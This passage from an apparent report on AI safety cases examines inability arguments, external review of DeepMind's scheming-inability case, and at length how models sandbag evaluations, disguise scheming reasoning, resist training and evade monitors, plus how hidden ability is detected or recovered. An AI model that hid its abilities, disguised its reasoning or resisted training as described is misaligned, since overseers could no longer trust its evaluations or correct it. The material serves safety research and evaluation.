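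The company first tries to show that the model is unable to scheme. It trains the model on a random half of its tests for scheming reasoning, to bring out as much ability as possible, and then scores it on the other half. The model does well on most of the tests where the scheming is visible in its written reasoning, and shows some basic ability to disguise it. Since people won't always be reading what the model writes, the company can't claim that the model is unable to scheme.

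The harm inability argument also fails. The model passes many of the sabotage tests, and when the company simulates the real job and instructs the agent to carry out the attack, the agent succeeds about half the time. The company has to rely on safeguards instead.

The figures are invented, but the simulation is a good example of a shared test. The company tells the agent to attack, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent would choose to do on its own. A dishonest employee could give the same instruction. If the agent had failed after a thorough effort to bring out its ability, the company would have had evidence against both misuse and misalignment dangers for this job.

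### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes two main premises in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

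Stealth here means the ability to act against the wishes of the model's overseers without their noticing. DeepMind divided situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and how companies train, use and oversee them; being able to use those facts to achieve something; and seeking out new information about the current setting. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the developer doesn't need to test separately for sabotage, persuasion and every other kind of damage.

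DeepMind supported the requirement for stealth by comparing the model with an employee. Oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. If a model works under comparable oversight, and resembles a person in the ways that matter, it would need to be as stealthy as those few employees to do the same. To support the premise that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, DeepMind relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

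DeepMind listed several reasons why the argument might fail. A model may act faster than its overseers and get more chances than an employee does. The company might supervise the model less closely to save money, and the model's skill in an area like programming might exceed what a human reviewer can follow. DeepMind also warned readers not to put much trust in its human comparison figures. It expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors, within four months.

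### How the reviewers examined it

Six people reviewed the case, each spending about a day a week on it for three months, which comes to about four months of full-time work in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had the chance to comment on a draft at the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They then checked the logic, worked out for themselves how severe harm could happen, weighed the test results and wrote counter-cases.

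The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy as DeepMind proposed, in order to offset the developer's bias in its own favour. They also held the case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. Almost any published AI safety case would do badly by that standard, and the reviewers say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing its tests.

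The reviewers reached the same verdict on situational awareness as on stealth. The results gave moderate support to the claim that the model didn't reliably show the kinds of awareness DeepMind had tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the ability in actual use. "Moderate" and "weak" describe how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The reviewers didn't attach probabilities to these verdicts.

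One reason for the weak verdict is that the tests of situational awareness overlap. Nine of the eleven required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimated that about three of the tests were truly distinct. A model might also fail such a test because it gives up too easily or handles software tools badly, even if it understands its situation well. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought that two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two others were weak evidence against it.

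The tests also mainly covered the model by itself. A deployed model comes with instructions, stored notes from earlier sessions, access to documents, and software that guides it through long tasks. It may learn from any of these where it is working and who is checking. Besides the plans that people can deliberately give a model, a company can accidentally give it situational awareness. If that happens, DeepMind's argument depends entirely on the model's lack of stealth.

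The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both situational awareness and stealth. Showing that it lacked one would be enough if severe harm required both, but the reviewers doubted that it does. A model with good situational awareness and no stealth might persuade employees to loosen their oversight, or do harm openly with the help of people who approved of it.

DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks stealth or situational awareness, which is easier than showing that it lacks both. To use invented numbers, if DeepMind is 80 per cent sure that the model lacks each one, and the two judgements are independent, it can be 96 per cent sure that the model lacks at least one (1 − 0.2²), but only 64 per cent sure that it lacks both. However, both judgements rest on the same kind of test. If a single flaw, such as deliberate underperformance by the model, would make both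 wrong together, DeepMind can be only 80 per cent sure that the model lacks at least one.

### An inability argument that depends on supervision

A model needs stealth only if someone is watching it. DeepMind worked out the level of stealth the model would need from the oversight it would work under, so this part of the argument holds only while that oversight is in place. The reviewers noted in their first reading that DeepMind called its case an inability argument, but its discussion of oversight suggested a control argument.

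If inability means that the model couldn't cause the harm even with all safeguards removed, the requirement for stealth doesn't fit the definition. A criminal who stole Gemini's weights could run the model on a private server, where it wouldn't need to hide from Google employees, so its lack of stealth wouldn't protect anyone.

DeepMind's case was also vague about the oversight it relied on. The reviewers found no description of who checks the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut it down. They found only a short paragraph supporting the comparison with employees, which they called an intuitive analogy.

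### Whether accidents refute a claim about deliberate harm

The reviewers dispute DeepMind's claim that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The best-known examples they cite are the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents.

One could reply that the accidents were too small to count as severe harm. DeepMind's case doesn't define the term, but Shah and colleagues define it as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They call this a very high bar, consider severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and leave the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold they could apply, so they set one at losses of over $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. CrowdStrike meets it, since they estimate losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million,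 so it does not. It is doubtful that either accident meets Shah and colleagues' definition.

The other reply is that an accident differs from an attack. The engineers at CrowdStrike had no covert plan, so their mistake may seem to have little to do with what a schemer would need. But the accident is evidence that a route to great damage existed that took very little stealth, because the checks on an update mostly examine the update itself. If a faulty file gets through when its author believes it is sound, an identical file would probably get through when its author knows it is faulty, unless someone questions the author closely.

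Companies send out enormous numbers of updates and very few cause a disaster, so an accidental disaster isn't evidence that anyone could have caused it on purpose. Someone who wanted to would have to know in advance which fault would both pass the checks and do enough damage. That takes technical foresight, which DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness weren't designed to measure. A saboteur who wanted to continue afterwards would also have to survive the investigation, which may well take stealth, but this wouldn't be necessary if one event did enough damage.

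The accidents suggest that severe harm, at least as the reviewers define it, doesn't always require stealth, which counts against DeepMind's premise. They don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such an event. To rule that out, DeepMind would need a harm inability argument, based on tests of whether the model can deliberately produce this kind of fault.

The reviewers briefly mention a third case that fits their argument better. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on bets that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had deliberately hidden from his managers. The loss was far above the reviewers' threshold. The case partly supports DeepMind, because Kerviel did have to conceal what he was doing. But the reviewers attribute the loss to a failure of oversight rather than exceptional stealth. If they are right, DeepMind set the required level of stealth too high,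 and a model could be dangerous without matching the most skilled humans.

### Reusing the argument outside Google

In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reported an attempt to adapt DeepMind's argument for a customer. Two of the researchers, Barrett and Bloomfield, had also worked on the external review, so this is not an independent second opinion. The team imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

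RobotCorp's safety requirement is much stricter than DeepMind's. RobotCorp must keep the chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months below 1 in 10,000, and unacceptable harm includes any death, more than one injury, or a loss of over $10 million. Evidence that a model can't cause a billion-dollar disaster does little to show that it won't kill a worker with a robot arm.

DeepMind's argument also assumed that the model would work under Google's oversight. A customer gets the model without the people and systems that monitor it at Google. The researchers therefore concluded that DeepMind's inability case was arguably a control case.

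The researchers dropped DeepMind's assumption that a company's oversight works as well against an AI system as against its employees. DeepMind had given no figure for how well oversight works, so no measurement could prove the assumption wrong, and in their view an argument that can't be proved wrong doesn't help a safety case. They instead required RobotCorp's checks to catch a set proportion of harmful changes planted by testers. They also gave the robots physical limits that no software can override. RobotCorp had not gathered evidence for any of this, so the researchers changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to keep paying for the safety work.

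The draft kept the inability argument as one of three supports, alongside the checks on code and the physical limits. The researchers recorded 18 defeaters against the whole case, 11 of which concerned inability. Three of those had high severity: a model might recognise a test and behave differently, the tests of stealth and situational awareness used the same method, and tools and stored notes might give the model stealth it lacked when tested alone. The researchers saw "a strong case for removing" the inability branch and expected to delete it from a later version.

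The count of defeaters slightly exaggerates the contrast between the inability branch and the others. The inability branch had already been through a long external review, and the researchers carried over many objections from that review, while the other branches were new and had no evidence to attack. A better reason for removing the inability branch is that the draft relied on it for extra confidence while describing it elsewhere as flawed. Poor scores on stealth tests might still give RobotCorp a rough idea of how strong its checks need to be, even if they can't support a claim that the agent is unable to do harm.

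The researchers also write that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's models showed when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. That incident is strong evidence against a scheming inability argument for those models. It is weaker evidence about harm inability, because a developer has to assess each harm separately. For example, a model that can hide its actions on a network may still be unable to produce a virus.

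They would still have liked a genuine inability argument, one that assumed nothing about oversight and so would hold wherever a customer installed the model, and even on a thief's computer.

RobotCorp's draft also left misuse to a separate safety case. When the researchers compared the draft with British government guidance on dishonest employees, they found two dangers it omitted. The agent might help an outsider get into RobotCorp's systems, and it might teach a malicious employee new skills.

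## What follows if the tested model hides its ability

A model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose. The researchers who drafted RobotCorp's safety case counted this among the most serious objections to its inability argument. The objection threatens every inability argument, because the developer infers that a model can't do something from its failure to do it in tests. If the model was hiding its ability, the developer loses the evidence against both misuse and misalignment.

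### Two reasons why a score may be too low

In their template for cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues distinguish two ways a test can understate a model's ability. One is under-elicitation, where the evaluators haven't found the right prompt, tool or training. The other is sandbagging, where the model deliberately does worse than it could, for instance so its developer won't shut it down.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt that supplies the skill itself doesn't count as reasonable. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, an evaluator may ask it to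 imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French dictionary. A capability that a model possesses but doesn't exhibit is hidden from anyone who doesn't know which prompt would bring it out. The paper cites research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who wrote prompts like those users' would have underrated the models.

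Ordinary under-elicitation shrinks as evaluators put in more work, and a second team with other methods will probably find some of what the first team missed. But a sandbagging model may deliberately underperform in every test it recognises, so a hundred more tests of the same sort may reveal nothing new. Its successes are still evidence of ability, because a model can't fake a server break-in that the evaluators can check.

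A model can sandbag without having plans of its own. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that bad actors could train a model to underperform on safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a company that would do this to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could also cause this underperformance by accident, if training meant to remove dangerous knowledge only suppresses it.

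Hiding a dangerous skill in a test also differs from holding back on useful work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the second. Its example is a kind of sabotage in which a misaligned model scans code for security flaws and keeps some of them to itself for later. Hiding a skill in a capability test threatens an inability argument more directly, because it falsifies the evidence.

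### Why an argument about misuse needs the same premise

Goemans and colleagues call sandbagging "less relevant in a safety case that strictly addresses misuse concerns". This is somewhat plausible, because a model that hides a skill from evaluators might also hide it from criminals, who then couldn't use it.

Suppose a model knows enough virology to work out why a difficult laboratory procedure keeps failing. It expects its developer to restrict it if the developer finds out, so it answers the test questions badly. The developer concludes that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon and releases it with light safeguards. But the skill is still in the weights, and if the model was hiding it only to get through the tests, it may answer users' questions properly once the tests are over.

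If the model keeps hiding the skill after release, a user who can fine-tune it may be able to bring the skill out. The user might not need training examples from biology. Taylor and colleagues trained one sandbagging model on a single worked answer to a difficult science question, and its score on hacking challenges rose by 17 percentage points. Finke and colleagues found that their early test models stopped withholding answers after fine-tuning on unrelated material. A customer who fine-tunes a model to change its writing style might therefore uncover a dangerous skill by accident.

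Goemans and colleagues' remark does hold in a narrow case. If people can reach the model only through the developer's own service, nobody steals the weights, and the model hides the skill from every customer as consistently as it did from the evaluators, then a criminal can't use the skill. But the developer is then relying on the model's unwillingness and its own security, rather than on an inability. Because the developer doesn't know about the unwillingness, it has no reason to preserve it, and the next update might remove it.

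A hidden capability is a more direct danger for misalignment, because the model that hid it can use it. The same hidden capability therefore defeats the inability arguments against both misuse and misalignment. A safety case that covers only misuse needs the premise that the model wasn't sandbagging just as much as one that covers misalignment.

### A premise that needs another argument

A low score is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. The developer can argue that it was trying because it is unable to sandbag, but that is another inability claim and needs its own tests, on which the model might also sandbag. Alternatively, the developer can argue that the model wouldn't sandbag, but this gives up the main attraction of an inability argument, which is that it doesn't require any trust in the model.

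Balesni and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote. They say a developer can't defend a test by claiming that the model is unable to sandbag if the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. For example, if a model scores badly on a test of whether it can recognise evaluations, the developer can't use that apparent inability to argue that the score is reliable. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on tests of this sort.

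A developer who switches to a control argument still has to show that the model isn't hiding its ability. Balesni and colleagues list the absence of sandbagging as necessary evidence for control arguments too. If a red team uses the model to attack the safeguards around it and the model holds back, those safeguards will look stronger than they are.

To avoid circular reasoning, the developer needs evidence that the model couldn't have distorted by deliberately doing badly. Balesni and colleagues suggest arguing that the model is unable to sandbag, that monitoring would have revealed sandbagging, or that the developer's measures prevent it.

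### Arguing that a model cannot sandbag

A model that sandbags for its own reasons has to work out that a high score would harm its aims, and then give worse answers than it could. Balesni and colleagues would check for this ability with their tests of scheming reasoning. If the model can't reason its way to scheming even when it is allowed to write out every step, it presumably can't plan to sandbag either.

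This is convincing for very weak models but much less so for recent ones. Nobody suspects GPT-2 of holding back, because it would have had to hide its ability from the start of training and in every use since. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. By the end of 2025, Taylor and colleagues wrote that leading models already had many of the necessary abilities, such as recognising evaluations and imitating a weaker system's performance.

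Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, examined whether leading models would reason about resisting their own training. Some did so explicitly once they had enough information about their training, and they did so more often when they came across that information in their working environment than when the researchers put it in the instructions. According to Jang and colleagues, these models were held back mostly by a weak tendency to act on such plans, not by an inability to form them. That is reassuring about current behaviour, but it supports a trustworthiness argument rather than an inability argument.

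A model's beliefs about a test can greatly affect its performance. In *Propensities Please* (October 2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues instructed Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with public weights, to pursue a goal and conceal it from its developers. They then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, they added a note saying that the questions were a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43 per cent of the questions with the note and on none without it.

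In many of the remaining cases, the model answered honestly because it doubted the note. Haroen and colleagues then fine-tuned it on invented documents that made the note believable. After this, it underperformed on 96 per cent of the questions with the note and, as before, on none without it. The model had been able to sandbag all along, but its doubt about the note had hidden that ability.

The researchers had to instruct Kimi to behave this way because they found no model that did so naturally. They had first given 13 open-weight models simple tests with an opportunity to misbehave, and no model reliably responded to a suspicion of being watched by concealing its aims. The tests covered deception in general, not sandbagging specifically. Haroen and colleagues also warn that their method can find nothing even when there is something to find, since the scenario may be unsuitable or the incentive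 too weak.

Developers publish capability thresholds, the scores or abilities at which they will add restrictions, and later models may read about these policies in training. A model with something to protect would then already have the belief that Haroen and colleagues had to implant with invented documents.

An argument that a model can't plan to sandbag also wouldn't cover a model that somebody has trained to do badly on certain tasks. That model's hidden skill would be just as useful to a criminal who found it.

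### Whether anyone would notice

A developer who can't rule out that a model is able to sandbag can try to catch it sandbagging. How well this could work depends on where the model does its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues distinguish scheming that is visible in the model's written reasoning, scheming that the writing disguises, and scheming done without written steps. A person or a second model can look for the visible kind. Balesni and colleagues thought it would be much harder to argue that monitoring is reliable if the model can disguise its reasoning, and impossible with 2024 methods if the model can scheme without writing its reasoning down.

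The best test of detection so far is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran with researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers made from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Cedar did badly on many kinds of task by imitating a much smaller model, while Oak did badly only on hacking challenges. Both did better when the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove the ability was still there. The other three models did not sandbag, but two of them had odd behaviours, such as switching languages halfway through an answer.

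A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which of five sets of tasks. The tasks ranged from graduate-level science questions to noughts and crosses. For comparison, the team had a small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase it spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It was over 90 per cent confident that each of the innocent models was sandbagging, and named Cedar as the only model fit for use.

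One of the innocent models was the small comparison model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team mistakenly found its poor performance suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. An evaluator deciding whether a model is unable or unwilling will often depend on a guess about how well such a model should perform.

The blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the readings. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's readings were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, but the probes didn't work for Oak.

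Asking a model directly whether it sandbags works poorly too. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested ordinary models with 11 yes-or-no questions of this kind, such as whether they had been trained to underperform on certain tests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly confessed on 3 of the 11, and a smaller one on 6. Confessions are therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, and we can hardly treat denials as strong evidence of honesty.

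Crude sandbagging is easier to spot. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25 per cent, so a model that scores far below that must be able to identify some of the right answers. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no innocent model. In the main game, the red team tried hard to fool the auditors, as a dishonest company might. Taylor and colleagues think that a model that sandbags for its own reasons could be easier to catch, if it has to reason about sandbagging in writing, or harder, if it adapts to the auditors' methods. The study had ten models and one blue team, so they don't offer a detection rate.

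### Training the model to do its best

A developer can try to prevent sandbagging instead of detecting it. The usual method is to fine-tune the model on correct answers before testing it, as Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical company did with a random half of its tests. It should be very hard for a model that has learned to do well on one half to fake inability on the other.

Greenblatt and colleagues first tested this method systematically in 2024. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered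 hidden ability in the others.

The quality of the examples mattered. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models improved but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. The researchers noted that this result weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which evaluators fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

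Fine-tuning also improved the blue team's results somewhat in the auditing game. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained them repeatedly on one correct answer per task, taken from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team identified it correctly, and the team also became less suspicious of one of the innocent models. But the team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges and wrongly cleared it, finishing with two right out of five. When the researchers did that training afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. For both sandbaggers, one correct example of the right task was enough to bring out their full hidden ability.

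Training on a different task was less reliable. It worked well on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but hardly at all on Oak. A developer who can't write an example of the dangerous task and trains the model on a safer one could therefore miss a model that hides only the dangerous skill. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier research, brought out no hidden ability.

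A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. One of the innocent models improved by 10 percentage points on the science questions. Oak gained only 13 points from its password, so the other 22 or so points of its improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from learning how to handle the task. The cause doesn't matter much for an inability argument, because an attacker could give the model the same training, and the developer should use the higher score either way. But a developer worried about misalignment would also want to know the cause, because a model that hid one skill may have hidden others, which makes its answers in every other safety test suspect.

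Fine-tuning on examples requires someone who can produce them. This is easy for a multiple-choice quiz, but there are no examples of an attack that no expert has ever carried out, and nobody should be making examples of a dangerous laboratory procedure. In these cases, developers turn to reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's attempts. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning often recovered the hidden ability, but it failed when the locked model's visible performance was so poor that it hardly ever produced a good answer to reward.

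Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could bring about that failure deliberately. They trained models to avoid successful actions on biosecurity and AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to bring the ability back. The models resisted while still performing well on related tasks, so a developer who sees no improvement after reinforcement learning can't conclude that the model lacks the ability. But monitors that read the models' reasoning or actions could detect the resistance, as could adding random noise to the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly recovered the suppressed ability.

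Even fine-tuning with good examples depends on assumptions about the model. Balesni and colleagues assume that the model can't interfere with its own training, an ability that may be far beyond current systems. They also note that on long tasks, the test no longer matches the training. Quiz questions in a test resemble those in training, but an agent that has taken twenty steps of its own is in a situation that no example covered. A capable model might notice the difference and go back to underperforming. Nobody knew in 2024 whether this would happen in practice.

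As an extra check, Balesni and colleagues propose testing a series of models that grow steadily in general ability. If each new model improves on the last at nearly everything, but its score on a dangerous skill stalls or drops, the developer should investigate. This works only if the skill normally improves predictably and the models are otherwise comparable. The earlier models must also have scored above zero on the test, because otherwise a model hiding its ability would get the same score as they did.

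### Looking inside the model

Two papers from the second half of 2026 recovered hidden ability by changing a model's internal activity. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sandbag on multiple-choice science questions in four different ways. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models. Tan and colleagues found that the early layers record something like a signal to underperform and that a later layer uses this signal when selecting an answer. When they reset the signal, at a layer between these, to the value it has when the model answers honestly, the model answered properly.

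This worked in 28 of 33 runs, and in the median run it closed 96 per cent of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores. But it failed at every layer on models locked by the fourth method, which spread the change over many layers. A second technique restored those models' full ability by replaying the internal traces that a password leaves when the model reads it. A developer may not be able to use the first technique on a real sandbagger. Tan and colleagues found the signal by comparing the model's activity on 40 questions in its honest and sandbagging states, so they had to know which state was which. The second technique needs no such comparison, and the exact password mattered little. But Tan and colleagues tried it only on models locked with a password, and a real sandbagger may not have one.

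*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters. It focused on their attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. When a model followed instructions to sandbag, groups of heads that normally worked together became less closely connected. Switching off the heads that changed most restored some of the suppressed ability, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly. Training a small adjustment to those heads restored more.

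One test used questions as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 14.5 per cent on it while sandbagging, well below what guessing would give. It averaged 58 per cent over five trials after light fine-tuning on correct answers to general-knowledge questions, and 63 per cent after training on the selected heads. The fine-tuning results varied by about 13 points either way, compared with under 3 for the selected heads. A developer who had fine-tuned the model only once could therefore have mistaken a middling score for the model's limit.

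On two password-locked versions of a Mistral model, fine-tuning did much worse. Full fine-tuning reached 28 per cent on one and 18 per cent on the other, while adjusting the heads reached about 52 per cent on both. Writing the first words of the answer for the model reached 57 and 50 per cent. In the auditing game, by contrast, prompts were unreliable and fine-tuning succeeded. The training examples may explain the difference, since Taylor and colleagues trained on the task they were testing.

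No single method reliably brings out a model's full ability, but each one gives a minimum for what the model can do. A developer should therefore apply several and base the inability argument on the highest score. If the scores differ widely, as they did on the Mistral models, there is little reason to think that even the highest one reflects the model's full ability.

All of these successes came on models that researchers had made to sandbag. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that such models follow a simple rule, while hidden ability in a real model might depend on context in more complicated ways. Finke and colleagues argue that if a test model reveals its hidden ability easily, success against it is due more to the model than to the method. They built one that kept withholding the harder flaws in computer code through ten rounds of questioning by another model, and that partly resisted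 further training. Its written reasoning showed that it had often found the flaws, but an evaluator who saw only its answers would have concluded that it couldn't find them.

### What a clean test result is worth

Even a small share of sandbagging models changes what a developer can conclude from a clean result. Suppose 20 per cent of new models have a dangerous capability, and 5 per cent of models sandbag, whether or not they have it. The tests miss the capability in 10 per cent of the honest models that have it and in 90 per cent of the sandbagging ones. Every model without the capability passes. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 models.

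| Type of model | Number of models | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Has the capability and is honest | 190 | 19 |
| Has the capability and sandbags | 10 | 9 |
| Lacks the capability | 800 | 800 |

Of the 828 models that pass, 28 have the capability, or about 3.4 per cent. If no model sandbagged, the tests would miss 20 of the 200 capable models, and the figure would be about 2.4 per cent. The difference is modest because sandbagging is rare. Only 5 per cent of all models sandbag, but 9 of the 28 capable models that pass do, or about 32 per cent, because the tests are much better at catching capable models that don't sandbag.

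Suppose the developer uses the clean result in two safety cases, one about misuse and one about misalignment. Each has a 3.4 per cent chance of resting on a false claim. Both rest on the absence of the same capability, so they fail in the same 28 models, and the chance that both fail is also 3.4 per cent. If the failures were independent, that chance would be about 0.1 per cent, roughly thirty times lower. These are the chances that the arguments fail, and a catastrophe would also require somebody, or the model, to use the capability.

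More tests of the same kind mainly catch honest capable models. Suppose a second round independently misses 10 per cent of the honest capable models that passed the first, while the sandbaggers behave the same way in both rounds. About two honest capable models and nine sandbaggers would remain. The chance that a model passing both rounds has the capability would fall to about 1.3 per cent, but more than four-fifths of the capable models that remain would be sandbaggers.

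The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that capable models are no more likely to sandbag than others. A model that lacks the capability cannot hide it, and sandbagging takes some skill. If all 50 sandbaggers were among the 200 capable models, 60 capable models would pass the first round, and a model with a clean result would have a 7 per cent chance of having the capability.

Nobody knows how many models sandbag. Haroen and colleagues found no natural concealment in 13 models, but even if those models were a random sample of all models and the tests caught every case, that result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent. At that rate, the original 3.4 per cent becomes about 6 per cent.

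Effective training would help more than repeating the tests. If fine-tuning on correct examples cut the share of capable sandbaggers that the tests miss from 90 to 20 per cent, the chance of a hidden capability after a clean result would fall to about 2.6 per cent, close to the figure without any sandbagging. The results with Cedar and Oak suggest that such a reduction is possible where someone can write a correct example of the task, but the developer can't assume it for skills that no evaluator has.

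## Whether inability lasts, and whether it can be produced by removing knowledge

A model that fails every test at full effort may still manage the same tasks a few months later if someone builds better software around it, trains it further or gives it more attempts. An inability argument has to account for this for as long as the model is in use. Developers have therefore looked for ways to make an inability last, mainly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model or removing it afterwards.

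### How a missing capability can arrive after the test

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement that people make to a model after its original training: giving it tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, building scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same gain on a benchmark. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

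These estimates are three years old and come from a review of other people's results. Even so, they show why it is hard to decide how much later improvement a safety case should allow for. The developer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch allowed for further training with over a tenth of the original computation. But if less than a hundredth can improve a model as much as training it with five times the original computation, the amount of computation an attacker uses is a poor guide to how much the model will improve. The developer would have to test the improvements, and can only test those that already exist.

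A fall in prices can make an unchanged model more dangerous. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in once in 1,000 independent attempts, and each attempt costs $100 (both figures are invented). An attacker with $10,000 can make 100 attempts and has about a 10 per cent chance of getting in. If the price falls to $10, the same money buys 1,000 attempts, and the chance rises to about 63 per cent. Repeating the original test would give the same score.

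A model can also learn things during use that it did not learn in training. Most simply, someone can paste a scientific paper into the prompt. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that can't develop a biological weapon until it is trained further on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, from which it infers the missing steps.

The table sets out what a malicious user and a misaligned model would each need in order to benefit.

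| Source of new ability | Malicious user | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolding and tools | Can download them or write them | Has whatever its developer or customers install, and can write more if it can run code |
| Fine-tuning | Needs the weights, or a company that offers fine-tuning as a service | Needs access to its own weights and enough computing power |
| Information in the prompt | Can paste in papers and manuals | Can look things up if it has a search tool or a company's documents |
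| Learning during use | Can teach the model over many sessions, if it retains anything between them | Can use whatever it retains from ordinary work |
| More attempts | Needs money, but less as prices fall | Needs computing power from its developer, or from somewhere else if it escapes |

Whether a misaligned model's inability lasts depends mostly on decisions the developer makes for commercial reasons. A company might give its coding agent a longer memory and a search engine to improve its work for customers. If the agent has aims of its own, it can use both to pursue them. Red-team tests run with last year's tools would then be poor evidence about this year's agent, even though nobody had attacked or retrained it.

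Clymer and colleagues suggest two remedies. The developer can keep testing the model after release, or it can forecast the model's capabilities, for instance from how capability has grown with training compute, and leave a comfortable safety margin. Continued testing works only while the weights are secure, because a developer who finds that a model has become dangerous must be able to withdraw it.

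### Why nobody can take back published weights

Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can then recall all the copies, as the International AI Safety Report points out in a passage that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote at the start of their paper *Deep Ignorance*.

A safety case normally covers a set period, such as the year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. If the developer publishes the model's weights, however, an inability argument has to cover all the tools, training methods and price cuts that anyone might come up with while copies of the model still exist. Suppose the published model can't complete a break-in, but six months later someone releases free scaffolding that lets it do so. The developer can test the model again and discover that the old safety case no longer holds, but the copies people already have will keep working.

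Publishing a model's weights also affects the risk from misalignment, because the developer can't supervise a misaligned model that users run on their own machines, with whatever tools and permissions they give it. Theft of the weights has a similar effect, though fewer people have a copy.

The developer of an open model can't rely on monitoring users or blocking their requests, so a lasting inability is more valuable to that developer than to the developer of a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to lag only six to twelve months behind closed ones. They also reported that users could undo existing protections, even those designed to resist tampering, within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step adjusts the model's weights once, using a small batch of examples).

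### Unlearning: removing knowledge from a finished model

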